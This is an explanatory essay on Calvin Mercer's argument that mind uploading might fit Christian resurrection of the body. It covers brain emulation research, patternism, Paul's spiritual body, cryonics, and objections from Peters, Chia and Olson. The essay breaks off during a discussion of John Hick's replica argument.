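# Calvin Mercer on mind uploading and the resurrection of the body

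## Mind uploading, bodily resurrection and Mercer's writings

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a human mind to a computer. Its technical name is whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure and information in enough detail for a computer to run it. The resulting digital mind would be an upload, and nobody has made a human one. It is an open question whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the human whose brain was copied. Häggström (2021) reviews both questions in *Aspects of Mind Uploading* and finds it as unclear as ever whether anyone ought to pursue the technology.

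The Apostles' Creed, an early Christian statement of belief that many churches still recite, closes with the resurrection of the body and everlasting life. On this view, God will raise the dead as whole persons with transformed bodies. Calvin Mercer, a professor of religion at East Carolina University, has argued since the 2000s that Christian theology can make room for radical human enhancements, perhaps including uploading. Uploading looks like the hardest of these to accommodate because it seems to leave the body behind, though how far it would do so depends partly on what emulation involves.

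### How emulation would work

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that neuroscientists are developing on worms, flies, fish and mice. Researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can in the living animal, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how each cell behaves. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain with chemicals that fix its structure, then cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and of the synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another.

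To make a connectome run, modellers write equations for its neurons. These can be as simple as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or detailed enough to follow the ion channels in a cell's membrane. The modellers then adjust the numbers in the equations until the model reproduces the activity they recorded earlier. Finally, they connect the model to a virtual or robotic body, whose sensors send it signals and whose limbs move according to its output, so that researchers can compare the behaviour with the animal's. Engineers want a body for practical rather than theological reasons, because a brain that receives no input and moves nothing is hard to test.

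Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. By this standard, chatbots that imitate the dead are not uploads, even if their conversation is convincing.

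All of this describes scan-and-copy, which destroys the original brain and starts a program from the data. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described another route, in which a robot surgeon operates on a patient who is awake. The surgeon scans a thin layer of brain, writes a program that does the same job, lets the patient check that nothing feels different, and removes the layer. It repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty and the program does everything the brain did. Nobody has a technique for this gradual replacement. Philosophers care about the difference because scan-and-copy leaves a gap between the old brain and the new program, and one scan could start several programs, while gradual replacement has no obvious moment when the patient stops existing and a copy begins.

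### What researchers had achieved by late 2026

The largest complete brain map by number of neurons is of a male fruit fly. HHMI Janelia announced it in October 2025 in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025), and *Cell* published the work in September 2026. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map contains 166,700 neurons, covers both the brain and the nerve cord, and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, put the number of connections at 125 million. The previous landmark, the female fly brain that the FlyWire consortium published in 2024, had 139,255 neurons.

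A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as a male fly's. Januszewski and Jain say that modelling it remains out of reach. Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. Zanichelli and colleagues list a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, of which people have checked a small part. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had finished proofreading 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

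Researchers have simulated much more of the brain than they have mapped, and the two achievements are easy to confuse. In November 2025 the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* described a model of an entire mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections, not from a scan of one mouse, so it could not continue the mind of any particular mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention simulations that approach the size of a human brain, but these use simplified neurons and test whether computers can handle the load, so they provide little evidence about uploading a person.

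Sebastian Seung, a leader of the female fly project at Princeton, came close to claiming that a fly had been uploaded when he told The New York Times (2024) that mind uploading, "for a fly, at least", was becoming mainstream science. Colleagues had built a computer model of the fly's brain that responded to simulated tastes with the signal to stick out the tongue. In 2026 the startup Eon Systems joined a fly brain model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* put the model's size at over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more careful and calls the fly a work in progress. After the release of the male map, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind such videos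 and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. He concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. He is right by the stricter definition of emulation, since matching a few behaviours falls well short of reproducing what causes them.

Mind uploading is held back less by the lack of a brain map than by not knowing how to turn one into a working simulation. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best figures, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, are about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Nor can anyone yet predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and many models leave out the chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond. The size of the human brain is also a problem. A synapse-level map of it would fill at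 least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Recent zebrafish projects paid about $100 per reconstructed neuron. At that price a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, before allowing for the fact that mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Funding continues nonetheless. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about the plan's feasibility and usefulness. A model that learns to predict brain data would not necessarily be an emulation.

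### Patternism

Even if mind uploading were technically possible, a person who hoped to survive by it would still need a reason to think that the upload was them. The usual reason is patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information, which could survive a change of material.

Moravec gave the view its best-known early statement in *Mind Children*, under the name "pattern-identity". He held that a person is the process going on in the head and body, so preserving the process preserves the person, whatever machinery carries it. On the rival view, "body-identity", a person is the particular stuff of a particular human body. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defended Moravec's position in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and adopted the label "patternist". Kurzweil argued that the body replaces most of its particles within months or years, yet nobody thinks the person has gone with them.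 He compared what stays to the shape a stream makes as it runs past rocks, which remains even though the water is always new.

A body replaces its matter gradually while the same organism stays alive. This is more like the gradual brain surgery Moravec imagined than like scanning a dead brain, so the comparison offers less support for uploading by scan than it seems to. Kurzweil recognized this difficulty and granted that it is hard to call a copy the same person when the original could still exist.

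Patternism is also a stronger claim than the claim that computers can think. Blackford's 2014 magazine essay *Would you upload yourself?* begins from the premise that minds are what happens when brains carry out complex computations, in which case powerful enough computers should be able to duplicate them. Someone could accept that and still reject patternism, because a computer might think exactly as a dead woman thought without being her.

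### Immortality of the soul and resurrection of the body

Patternism can sound like Plato's teaching that the soul is immaterial, survives the body's death, and is better off without the body. Many people, including many Christians, picture the afterlife in roughly this way. If Christian hope were of that kind, uploading would be a fairly close technological counterpart, because the mind would leave the body behind.

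Mercer (2017), in *Resurrection of the Body and Cryonics*, uses two Greek words to distinguish resurrection from immortality. *Athanasia*, the usual word for immortality, literally means "not death". *Anastasis*, the word for resurrection, combines "up" and "stand", and so presupposes that the person has died. The apostle Paul, the main early source for the Christian doctrine, drew on a Jewish understanding that scholars call psychosomatic unity, in which a person is one whole of mind and body rather than a soul living in a body. On this view, a person would not survive if only the soul did, so God has to raise the whole person, including a body.

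Paul expects believers to be raised with a changed and imperishable body like that of the risen Jesus, which he calls a "spiritual body" (*soma pneumatikon*, 1 Corinthians 15:44). Lazarus, by contrast, whom Jesus brings back to life in the Gospel of John, presumably lives much as before until he dies again.

The contrast between the two words is not absolute, since Paul himself uses *athanasia* in the same chapter, where he writes that the mortal must put on immortality (1 Corinthians 15:53). Unlike Plato, who held that the soul has always been immortal, Paul describes immortality as something a mortal person receives when God changes them. Later Christians often combined the two ideas and taught that the soul waits between death and the last day. Mercer observes that the Bible has very little about this intermediate state and that early theologians such as Origen and Augustine developed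 the idea. He also admits that some Christians in every period have opposed psychosomatic unity, but maintains that academic theologians now broadly agree that persons are embodied.

An upload does not fit neatly with either Plato's idea of the soul or psychosomatic unity. Unlike Plato's soul, a pattern needs some physical material to hold it, such as a computer. But patternists think it doesn't matter which material that is, and this is what worries people who take psychosomatic unity seriously.

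### Mercer's career and writings on the subject

Mercer has done as much to organise this field as to argue in it. He was the founding chair of the group on human enhancement and transhumanism at the American Academy of Religion, the main scholarly association for the study of religion in the United States. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. With the social theorist Steve Fuller, Mercer edits Palgrave Studies in the Future of Humanity and Its Successors, a book series with fourteen volumes in print. He also trained in clinical psychology and practised part-time for about a decade, according to the theologian Ted Peters in an introduction to their debate, *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer* (Peters and Mercer, 2026). Mercer has been an academic adviser to the Christian Transhumanist Association, which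 encourages a positive attitude to human enhancement technologies, and he writes about Christian transhumanism from a sympathetic position.

Mercer's writings on this subject begin with cryonics, the practice of preserving legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can restore them. In 2008 he published "Cryonics and Religion: Friends or Foes?" in the magazine *Cryonics*. Cryonics differs from uploading in that its simplest form would repair the original brain rather than copy it.

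Emulation became a main subject of Mercer's writing in 2015, with two journal articles: "Whole Brain Emulation Requires Enhanced Theology, and a 'Handmaiden'" in *Theology and Science* and "Bodies and Persons" in *Dialog*. The chapters *Mind Uploading and Christian Theology* and *A Theological Assessment of Whole Brain Emulation* followed in 2016 and 2017. Mercer's article on resurrection and cryonics, also published in 2017, mostly keeps cryonics and uploading separate. He writes that restoring a frozen person to health need not raise doubts about who has come back, whereas uploading could. Yet if uploading exists by the time doctors can revive anyone, a frozen patient might return as an upload, and the two discussions would then overlap.

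Mercer's chapter *Mind Uploading, Embodied Existence, and Personal Identity* (2019) was intended for the collection *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics*, which appeared in 2022. His *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings* (2020) widens the question from the survival of existing people to the standing of new kinds of being, with uploads among other examples. *Religion and the Technological Future* (2021), a textbook he wrote with the ethicist Tracy Trothen of Queen's University in Canada, covers several religions and includes the chapter *Mind Uploading* (2021). In the 2026 debate, Mercer argues that society should support AI for enhancing humanity and even for generating a posthuman species. A posthuman is a being, either altered by technology or newly created, that is no longer clearly human.

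### Uploading as a path to superintelligence

In his 2017 cryonics article, Mercer makes the questionable claim that, according to experts, uploading is likely the surest path to superintelligence, meaning intelligence that greatly surpasses the general human level. He cites page 50 of *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Bostrom's view was more qualified. In the summary of his chapter on possible paths, he saw a strong case that emulation would eventually succeed, because it mainly needs step-by-step technical improvements and no theoretical breakthrough. If Mercer means only this by "surest", Bostrom gives him some support. But Mercer's sentence does not convey that Bostrom thought artificial intelligence was fairly likely to arrive first even if emulation advanced quickly, since AI developers could borrow from half-finished emulations.

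AI did pull ahead of brain emulation, and it did so without borrowing from it. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are networks whose internal numbers developers adjust, using huge amounts of text and other data, until the networks perform well. None is a copy of a person's brain. The mistake does little damage to Mercer's theology, because whether an upload could count as a resurrected person does not depend on which technology reaches superintelligence first. His emphasis has also shifted. The 2020 article already treats superintelligent machines and emulated brains as separate cases, and in the debate with Peters he expects that the development of AI, rather than the copying of brains, might help bring about a posthuman species.

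## Mercer's case that an upload could fit the idea of resurrection

### Peters's charge and Mercer's reply

Ted Peters, the Lutheran theologian who debated Mercer in 2026, uses the term "cybernetic immortality" for endless life as a disembodied mind in a computer. In *Radical Life Extension?* (2024), a column for the religion website Patheos, he contrasts it with the resurrection of the body. Cybernetic immortality reminds him of the philosopher René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances that God could pull apart. Peters reads Paul as ruling out any such separation. On this reading, Paul's phrase for the ordinary human body, *soma psychikon*, means a body with a soul or mind, and all of it dies. God then raises a spiritual body, which Peters describes as "still a body, only healed".

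In his essay "Resurrection of the Very Embodied Soul?", Peters argues that Christian salvation does not depend on a soul separable from the body, according to a summary by Counterbalance, a website on science and religion. He thinks neuroscience and Christian tradition both support the view that human selves are embodied. Mercer accepts this too, so they disagree about whether an upload could be embodied.

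Some transhumanists do hope to leave the body behind, and the charge is fair against that hope. In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (2024), Peters quotes Moravec's suggestion that thinking might lose every trace of the original body. Moravec thought the resulting mind "would be hardly human".

Mercer answered an earlier version of the charge in *Bodies and Persons* (2015). According to its abstract, he takes Peters's criticism as a caution and agrees that radical transhumanists seek disembodied intelligence. But he points out that this intelligence could appear in a virtual or robotic body. An upload could then have a body, though one very unlike flesh and blood. Mercer asks why God's promise could not apply to an upload if it could also be a person.

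Uploads need not be bodiless. Neuroscientists already connect models of animal brains to virtual bodies. Peters later largely conceded the point in *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (2019), where he wrote that uploading would require disembodied intelligence, but also that we would have "new bodies, namely, machines". He then questioned whether the result would still be human.

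It is less clear that having a body is enough for psychosomatic unity, which requires the body to be part of the person. An upload that controlled one robot on Monday, another on Tuesday and none on Wednesday would have had two bodies only in the way that a driver has had two cars. Plato's soul could have bodies in that way too. An upload might come closer if all its sensation and action ran through one body and its thinking broke down without that body. Engineers could perhaps build such an upload, but uploading does not require that design.

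A virtual body is a harder case than a robot because it exists only inside a simulation, where the same computer simulates both the body and the chair it sits on. It may qualify as embodiment if that means sensing and acting from a particular place in a world. It may not if embodiment means physicality, the word Mercer often uses in his later article on cryonics, because the only physical thing present is the computer.

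### What resurrection involves

In *Resurrection of the Body and Cryonics*, Mercer names at least three aspects of Christian resurrection: embodiment, transformation and continuity of personal identity. Paul calls the risen Christ the "first fruits" of those who have died (1 Corinthians 15:20–23), meaning the first part of a harvest that will include believers. Mercer therefore treats the risen Jesus as the model for everyone else's resurrection and draws on the Gospel stories as well as Paul.

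**Embodiment** follows from psychosomatic unity. Mercer adds that it fits the rest of Christian doctrine, in which God creates a physical world, takes on a human body in Jesus, and finally makes a new heaven and a new earth. To support this link, he cites his other 2015 article, "Whole Brain Emulation Requires Enhanced Theology, and a 'Handmaiden'".

**Transformation** means God changes the body rather than simply repairing it. Paul contrasts a perishable, dishonoured and weak body with one that is imperishable, glorious and powerful (1 Corinthians 15:42–43). In the Gospels, the risen Jesus vanishes from sight after a meal (Luke 24:31) and enters a room whose doors are shut (John 20:26). Mercer reads these descriptions as the early Christians' creative attempts to picture a hope they could not describe precisely. He does not think the descriptions are literally relevant to a scientific age.

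**Continuity of personal identity** means that the person who rises is the same person who died. Jesus tells his disciples to look at his hands and feet, and says that a spirit does not have flesh and bones as he has (Luke 24:39). Thomas refuses to believe until he can touch the wounds, and Jesus invites him to do so (John 20:25–27). Paul compares resurrection to a seed that goes into the ground and comes up as a plant of its kind (1 Corinthians 15:35–41). Mercer concedes that how God would preserve identity is a mystery.

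In one of these stories, two disciples meet Jesus on the road to Emmaus and do not recognise him until he breaks bread with them (Luke 24:13–35). James McBride of New York University, who makes an argument close to Mercer's, takes the story to mean that a resurrected body need not look like the old one in *Where, O Death, Is Your Sting?* (2022). The story still treats Jesus as the same person, so his identity does not depend on his appearance.

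These criteria explain why Mercer says that Jesus resuscitated Lazarus, whereas God resurrected Jesus. Lazarus leaves the tomb with a body and is still Lazarus, but nothing in the story suggests that his body has changed. The same is true of Jairus's daughter, the girl whom Jesus restores to life in Mark 5. Transformation is the only one of the three criteria that separates these cases from Jesus's resurrection, and an enhancement technology might seem to offer it.

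### Coma, resuscitation or resurrection

Mercer first applies the criteria to cryonics, and he considers three ways in which Christians might interpret a successful revival.

The first treats the frozen person as someone in a very long coma. Alcor, a leading cryonics organisation, would like people to see it this way. It calls its members "patients", regards death as a process that cooling can interrupt, and points out that doctors already freeze and revive human embryos. Mercer doubts that the public or the churches will ever accept cryonics as ordinary medicine. He also thinks that centuries or millennia of unconsciousness differ too much from a coma for the comparison to hold.

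A revival might instead resemble the raising of Lazarus. God would use cryonics to bring someone back to the same kind of body, but doctors would have cured the cancer that was killing them.

Mercer thinks resurrection is the most likely interpretation of reviving a frozen person. Nobody is close to doing this, so anyone who manages it will probably also have advanced robotics, artificial intelligence, tissue regeneration and nanotechnology. The patient would then return transformed. Mercer also wonders whether the frozen interval could correspond to purgatory, the state in which Catholics believe God purifies the dead before they enter heaven.

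The length of time matters less than Mercer suggests. If doctors revived a woman after a thousand years and only cured her cancer, the comparison with Lazarus would still fit. His preference for resurrection depends on a forecast about the technology available at revival, and a revival without enhancements would not meet his criteria.

It is also unclear whether the patient has died. Mercer admits that resurrection comes after death, while Alcor says cryonics begins before death is complete. He answers that law and society regard frozen people as dead, so they would see a revival as bringing back the dead. People may well describe it that way, but they could be wrong. If the woman had been recoverable all along, one could reasonably conclude that the doctors who pronounced her dead were mistaken.

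McBride offers a better answer, borrowed from the theologian John Caputo. Paul expected Jesus to return while some believers were still alive, and he thought they would put on immortality without dying first. Strictly speaking, though, these believers would be changed rather than raised, so the example helps Mercer describe uploading as a transformation more than as a resurrection.

### The argument from the spiritual body

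Some of Alcor's patients have chosen to preserve only their heads, in the expectation that future medicine will provide a new body. Mercer anticipates the objection that such a body, whether regrown or robotic, would not consist of the same kind of material as the old one. His reply is the central argument of the article, and it can be set out in steps:

1. A resurrected person must have a body.
2. Paul's spiritual body meets this requirement.
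3. The spiritual body differs in composition from the body that died, since it can pass through doors.
4. So a body can differ in composition from the one that died and still meet the requirement.
5. So theologians who accept the spiritual body cannot reject a robotic body merely because it consists of different material. They need some other reason.

Mercer makes this argument about preserved heads. Extending it to uploads requires only his 2015 claim that an upload could have a robotic body.

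If the first three steps are true, the rest follows, but the conclusion is modest. A change of material does not rule out resurrection, but that doesn't mean any material will do. A bridge can be built of steel instead of stone, but not of paper. Mercer puts the burden of explanation on his opponents, so his argument holds only if they cannot meet it.

They have at least two ways to try, one of which is to distinguish transforming a body from replacing it. Mercer writes that the risen Jesus had "the same body, albeit transformed", and the wounds that Thomas wants to touch are wounds in the body that died. The seed also becomes the plant by growing. Restoring a whole frozen body looks like this kind of transformation, while scanning a brain and starting a program in a robot looks more like replacement.

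This is a serious objection, but it raises a difficulty of its own. Christians also expect God to raise people whose bodies rotted or burned long ago and whose atoms have since passed into other living things. A theologian who insists that the new body must come from the old one needs to explain how that happens in these cases. Anyone who answers that God can provide a new body has given up the claim that it must grow from the old one, and the remaining difference is whether God or engineers provide the body.

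The Lutheran theologian Jamie Fowler, whom Peters interviewed in his Patheos column *What about the body?* (2023), objects that resurrected bodies "cannot be manufactured" because resurrection is the work of God alone. Peters concludes in the same column that there is "no consonance" between cybernetic immortality and resurrection. Fowler's objection would apply even to a manufactured body of flesh and blood, so Mercer's point about composition does not affect it.

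Mercer adopts the theologian Philip Hefner's idea of the created co-creator, which holds that humans are created by God but also share in God's continuing creation. Mercer writes that God can therefore work through radical technologies, just as God works through the hands of a cancer doctor. On this view, God could use engineers to raise the dead, but the argument gives no reason to think that God would. The comparison with medicine also doesn't show that an upload would be a resurrection, since Christians who pray for a surgeon's success don't usually call the patient's recovery one.

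### How different is the spiritual body?

The third step, that the spiritual body differs in composition, is the most open to dispute. Mercer's evidence is the story of Jesus and the doors, which comes from John's Gospel, not from Paul. He also says such stories are not literally relevant today. He can still use them against theologians who take them literally, but they provide little support for his own view.

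The Bible seems to offer support both for and against Mercer's argument. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Aspire to Embodied Immortality* (2024) describes a friend of the writer who told some Christians that Jesus rose with his own flesh and bones. They objected by quoting Paul's statement that "flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God" (1 Corinthians 15:50). Luke's Gospel supports the friend. Mercer's argument is stronger if Paul is talking about what bodies are made of than if "flesh and blood" is only his way of describing people as weak and mortal. Three verses later, Paul writes of the mortal putting on immortality, which sounds more like a change to the old body than an exchange for another.

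McBride reports that the philosopher P. W. Gooch thought Paul's resurrection body might be no different from a disembodied person, with consciousness and memory but no extension in space. Another philosopher, Bruce Reichenbach, replied that *soma*, Paul's word for body, must have some link to the physical. If Gooch is right, even a bodiless upload might fit Paul's idea of resurrection, but Mercer could no longer use embodiment as a criterion. Mercer's case works only if Reichenbach is right about the body and a broad range of physical bodies can count as resurrection bodies.

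Mercer calls the idea of a spiritual body "arguably, incoherent". He asks how material and spiritual forms could interact, then excuses Paul because he was a missionary writing letters to particular churches, not a systematic theologian. This criticism is awkward for Mercer's own argument, which uses the spiritual body as its main precedent. If the idea is incoherent, nobody can say how a spiritual body's composition compares with a robot's.

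Peters's reading would largely resolve the puzzle about interaction. If *soma psychikon* means a body with a soul, not a body made of soul, then *soma pneumatikon* need not mean a body made of spirit. It could mean a physical body to which God's Spirit gives life. But this reading also removes much of the reason for thinking that "spiritual" describes a different material, so it is hard to see how Mercer could get both a clearer idea of the spiritual body and a stronger precedent for robots from this phrase alone.

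Mercer would do better to rely on a general principle about persons, such as one McBride quotes from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. She held that human persons must have bodies but need not have the particular bodies they do have, and thought a person might survive the gradual replacement of organic cells with bionic ones. Her principle would support a robotic body without any claim about what the risen Jesus was made of. However, McBride uses it to defend a living brain in a robotic body, and thinks it unlikely that anyone could duplicate a whole human brain. Extending the principle to an upload would require the further assumption that a person can survive the loss of the brain.

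### Four cases

The table applies Mercer's criteria to two forms of cryonics and two of uploading. "Mercer" marks a verdict that he gives or clearly implies. The other verdicts are inferences from his criteria.

| Case | Embodied? | Transformed? | Same person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole frozen body, restored | Yes (Mercer) | Probably, if revival brings enhancements; no, if doctors only cure the disease (Mercer) | Yes (Mercer) |
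| A preserved head with a regrown or robotic body | Yes (Mercer) | Probably (Mercer) | Probably, because the original brain survives (inferred) |
| An upload in a robot | Yes (Mercer, in 2015) | Yes (inferred) | Unsettled (Mercer) |
| An upload with no body | No (inferred) | The mind may change, but there is no body to transform (inferred) | Unsettled (Mercer) |

Mercer's favourable verdict of 2017, which he calls qualified, is about cryonics and covers only the first two rows of the table. The verdict is less secure for a preserved head than for a whole body, because some theologians think that part of a person's memory lies outside the brain. The article's doubts about identity concern uploads, any number of which could be made from one scan.

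The bodiless upload fails on embodiment, so Mercer's criteria lead to the same answer as Peters's. They lead to different answers for an upload in a robot. It does well on transformation, since a body of metal and silicon differs more from ordinary flesh than a thawed patient's body would after any medical treatment. But the more completely a technology replaces the old person, the harder it is to show that the old person is still there. Lazarus has the opposite problem, since he is undoubtedly the same person but shows no sign of having changed.

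### Does uploading affirm Paul?

In March 2017, two months before the cryonics article, Mercer was the guest on the Christian Transhumanist Association's podcast *Theology & the Trickiest Questions in Transhumanism* (2017). The episode notes contain a stronger claim for uploading: "Mind Uploading is an affirmation of what St Paul says about resurrection". According to the notes, uploading might also look more like Christian resurrection than other forms of radical life extension do. The notes are a summary, so the wording may not be Mercer's own.

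The comparison has some merit. A drug that stopped ageing would keep people in the bodies they already have, which is closer to Lazarus's return to life than to the resurrection of Jesus. Uploading would at least give them a different kind of existence, as Paul expects resurrection to do. But Paul also expects the same person to rise, and uploading fits his view least well on this point. Anyone who says that uploading affirms Paul's view is assuming that the upload would be the same person.

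According to the notes, "substrate-independent minds" is a better term than "mind uploading" because it refers to minds that could run on more than one material, without suggesting that a mind must exist without a body. For someone like Peters, though, the word "independent" only restates the problem with patternism.

Mercer's later statements are more cautious. In 2020, he wrote that uploading raises questions about personal identity and the role of embodiment in personhood. He also called an upload a new "creature" in at least some sense. That could mean a new individual rather than the person who died, but it does not have to, because Paul calls any Christian believer a new creation (2 Corinthians 5:17) without meaning that someone else has replaced the believer.

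In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*, Mercer acknowledges that Paul did not have modern technology in view. He proposes only that the spiritual body makes radical enhancement "theologically thinkable". His argument about bodily composition can support this limited claim because it removes one reason for ruling out robotic bodies in advance, but it cannot show that the person in the robot is the one who died.

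## Whether an upload would be the same embodied person

Mercer's criterion that the person who rises be the person who died is the hardest for an upload to meet. He devoted a 2019 chapter to the problem, subtitled "Is There a Theological Way Through this Transhumanist Program?" His university's catalogue lists the chapter without a summary. A brain scan might leave out too much of a person, and even a perfect copy might not be the same person.

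### What a brain scan would leave out

In *Digital Immortality?*, Roland Chia (2023), who teaches Christian doctrine at Trinity Theological College in Singapore, argues that a scan would leave out too much. He takes much of his evidence from Mercer and Trothen's 2021 textbook, quoting their view that body, soul, spirit and mind are aspects of one integrated person rather than separate parts. He also cites their points that the brain's 80 to 90 billion neurons constantly interact with the rest of the body, and that some 100 trillion gut bacteria can affect a person's mood. Emulating the brain alone could therefore miss much of the self.

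Chia's conclusion is stronger than the passages he quotes. Mercer and Trothen write that the biology provides "a basis for the argument" that the self is inseparable from flesh and blood, but they don't clearly accept that argument there. Chia calls it "quite untenable" that the whole self could move to an artificial body. The textbook is the only work by Mercer that he cites, and he uses it to support his case.

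The bacteria show that the body influences the mind, which few people doubt, but it doesn't follow that they are part of the person. A course of antibiotics can kill many of them, and nobody thinks the patient has become someone else.

Chia also appeals to body memory, the idea that people keep some of their past in their bodies and not only in their brains. For example, a woman with advanced dementia might forget the name of her church and still kneel at the right moment in the service. Mercer mentions body memory in *Resurrection of the Body and Cryonics*, but as a possible objection to freezing only a patient's head. Both cite a 2014 article on dementia by the theologian John Swinton.

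Habits such as kneeling depend heavily on the brain, so a good scan should capture much of what people call body memory. Anything stored outside the brain is a bigger problem. *AI and the Afterlife*, a report from the religion and society think tank Theos, quotes Noreen Herzfeld, a professor of science and religion, as saying that a complete model of the human mind would have to include the gut and its bacteria. That would make uploading much harder because more of the body would have to be scanned, but it doesn't show that no scan could be enough.

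Researchers on embodied cognition claim that the body does some of the thinking, which a larger scan might not capture. Lorrimar (2019), in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, gives examples from everyday language. People speak of a warm welcome because physical affection warms them, and of climbing the career ladder because they have seen levels rise as quantities increase. Lorrimar suggests that an upload would remember having a body and so would still understand these metaphors, much as people who go deaf late in life tend to keep their speech patterns. Over time, though, its language and thinking could drift from ours.

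Lorrimar does not think theology has to forbid uploading. She points out that Paul's imperishable resurrection body also differs radically from present bodies, and she wants theologians to study how new forms of embodiment would change worship and faith. This is close to Mercer's position, though she does not cite him. Theos uses her work to support a much harsher verdict, that the trend towards escaping the body through technology is "inherently dehumanising".

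People's thinking also changes when they lose a limb or their sight, yet they remain the same people, so evidence that an upload would think differently is weak evidence that it would be someone else. *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* (2017) identifies a deeper conflict. On the embodied view, a mind's identity depends on the details of its physical constituents, so the same mind could not simply move to new ones.

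### Aquinas and the charge of reincarnation

Chia's theological case relies on the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who took from Aristotle the idea that the soul is the form of the body. A form is what makes matter the kind of thing it is. Aristotle compared body and soul to wax and the shape pressed into it. Nothing has to fasten the shape to the wax, because they are not two objects. In the same way, the soul makes flesh and bones a living human being. Like Peters, Chia thinks that transhumanists follow Descartes instead.

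He concludes that uploading is closer to reincarnation than to resurrection. Uploading would join the mind to a machine that had no part in the dead person's life, whereas in resurrection God raises the body that died. Aquinas taught that the raised body would be numerically the same body and that God would supply any missing parts.

This lets Chia answer Mercer's argument from the spiritual body, because Chia objects to the robot's history as well as its material. He follows Augustine in taking "spiritual" to describe flesh that is subject to the spirit.

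Paul's comparison with a seed gives some support to each side. The plant grows from the seed, as Chia's view requires. But Paul tells the Corinthians that they do not sow the body that is to be, and that God gives each seed a body as he chooses (1 Corinthians 15:37–38), which seems closer to Mercer's view.

Chia is also less clear about the soul than his argument requires. He says that for Aquinas the soul is inseparable from the body, yet he describes the body returning to the soul at the resurrection, which is possible only if they had been apart. Aquinas did believe that the soul continues after death in an incomplete state. If a body has rotted away and God has to supply nearly all of it, the risen person must be the same person mainly because of the soul. It is then harder to see why God could not give that soul a metal body. Aquinas could reply that a human soul can be the form only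 of a human body, but that reply relies on human nature rather than shared history.

The charge of reincarnation is also weaker against Moravec's gradual surgery. Chia discusses the ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about a ship whose owners replace its planks one by one. He accepts that common sense and the law treat someone as the same person despite a similar turnover of cells. A brain rebuilt piece by piece would share the person's history, unlike a machine started from a scan.

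### One scan, ten copies

Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. Two new coins may be exactly alike, but they are still two coins. The duplication objection is that uploading can produce only the kind of sameness that two coins have. Suppose a clinic scans a woman called Ruth:

1. The scan does not harm her, and the clinic starts one upload. Ruth could go home and die in a road accident while the upload carried on, so there are two individuals and the upload is not Ruth.
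2. The clinic starts nine more uploads from the same scan. There are now ten uploads and Ruth. If each upload were Ruth, they would all be one another too, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. But the clinic could switch off one and leave nine running.
3. Now suppose that the scan had killed Ruth and the clinic had started only one upload. The clinic would have made this upload in the same way as the one in the first case. If that one was not Ruth, it is hard to see how her death could turn this one into her.

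Chia also uses the example of ten copies and compares a copy and its original to identical twins. He cites Mercer and Trothen's textbook for the objection, so Mercer is aware of it.

A common reply is that an upload is Ruth as long as nobody makes a second one. The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, considers this rule arbitrary, because starting a second upload does nothing to the first. The rule also implies, absurdly, that if Martians secretly scanned a man's brain and started a copy, he would cease to exist in mid-sentence without anyone noticing, because there would be two candidates. Defenders could add that the original always counts as the same person if he survives, but the obvious reason is that he still has his body. They would then have to explain why the body matters in this case but not when the scan destroys it.

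Olson thinks the underlying difficulty is that people are material things. A material thing can replace all its matter gradually but not all at once, so a dog, for example, can't be sent by telegraph. Gradual replacement comes closer to meeting this condition. It also makes duplicates much harder to produce, because the surgeon never has a complete scan to copy from.

### Could God raise the same person twice?

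Olson points out that resurrection faces a similar difficulty, because someone whose body has decayed must somehow exist again. The philosopher John Hick thought God could bring this about by re-creating people. In *Death and Eternal Life* (1976), he imagined a man who vanishes in one place while an exact "replica", with all his memories, appears in another. Hick argued that we would regard the replica as the same man, and that we should say the same if the man died and the replica appeared in a resurrection world.

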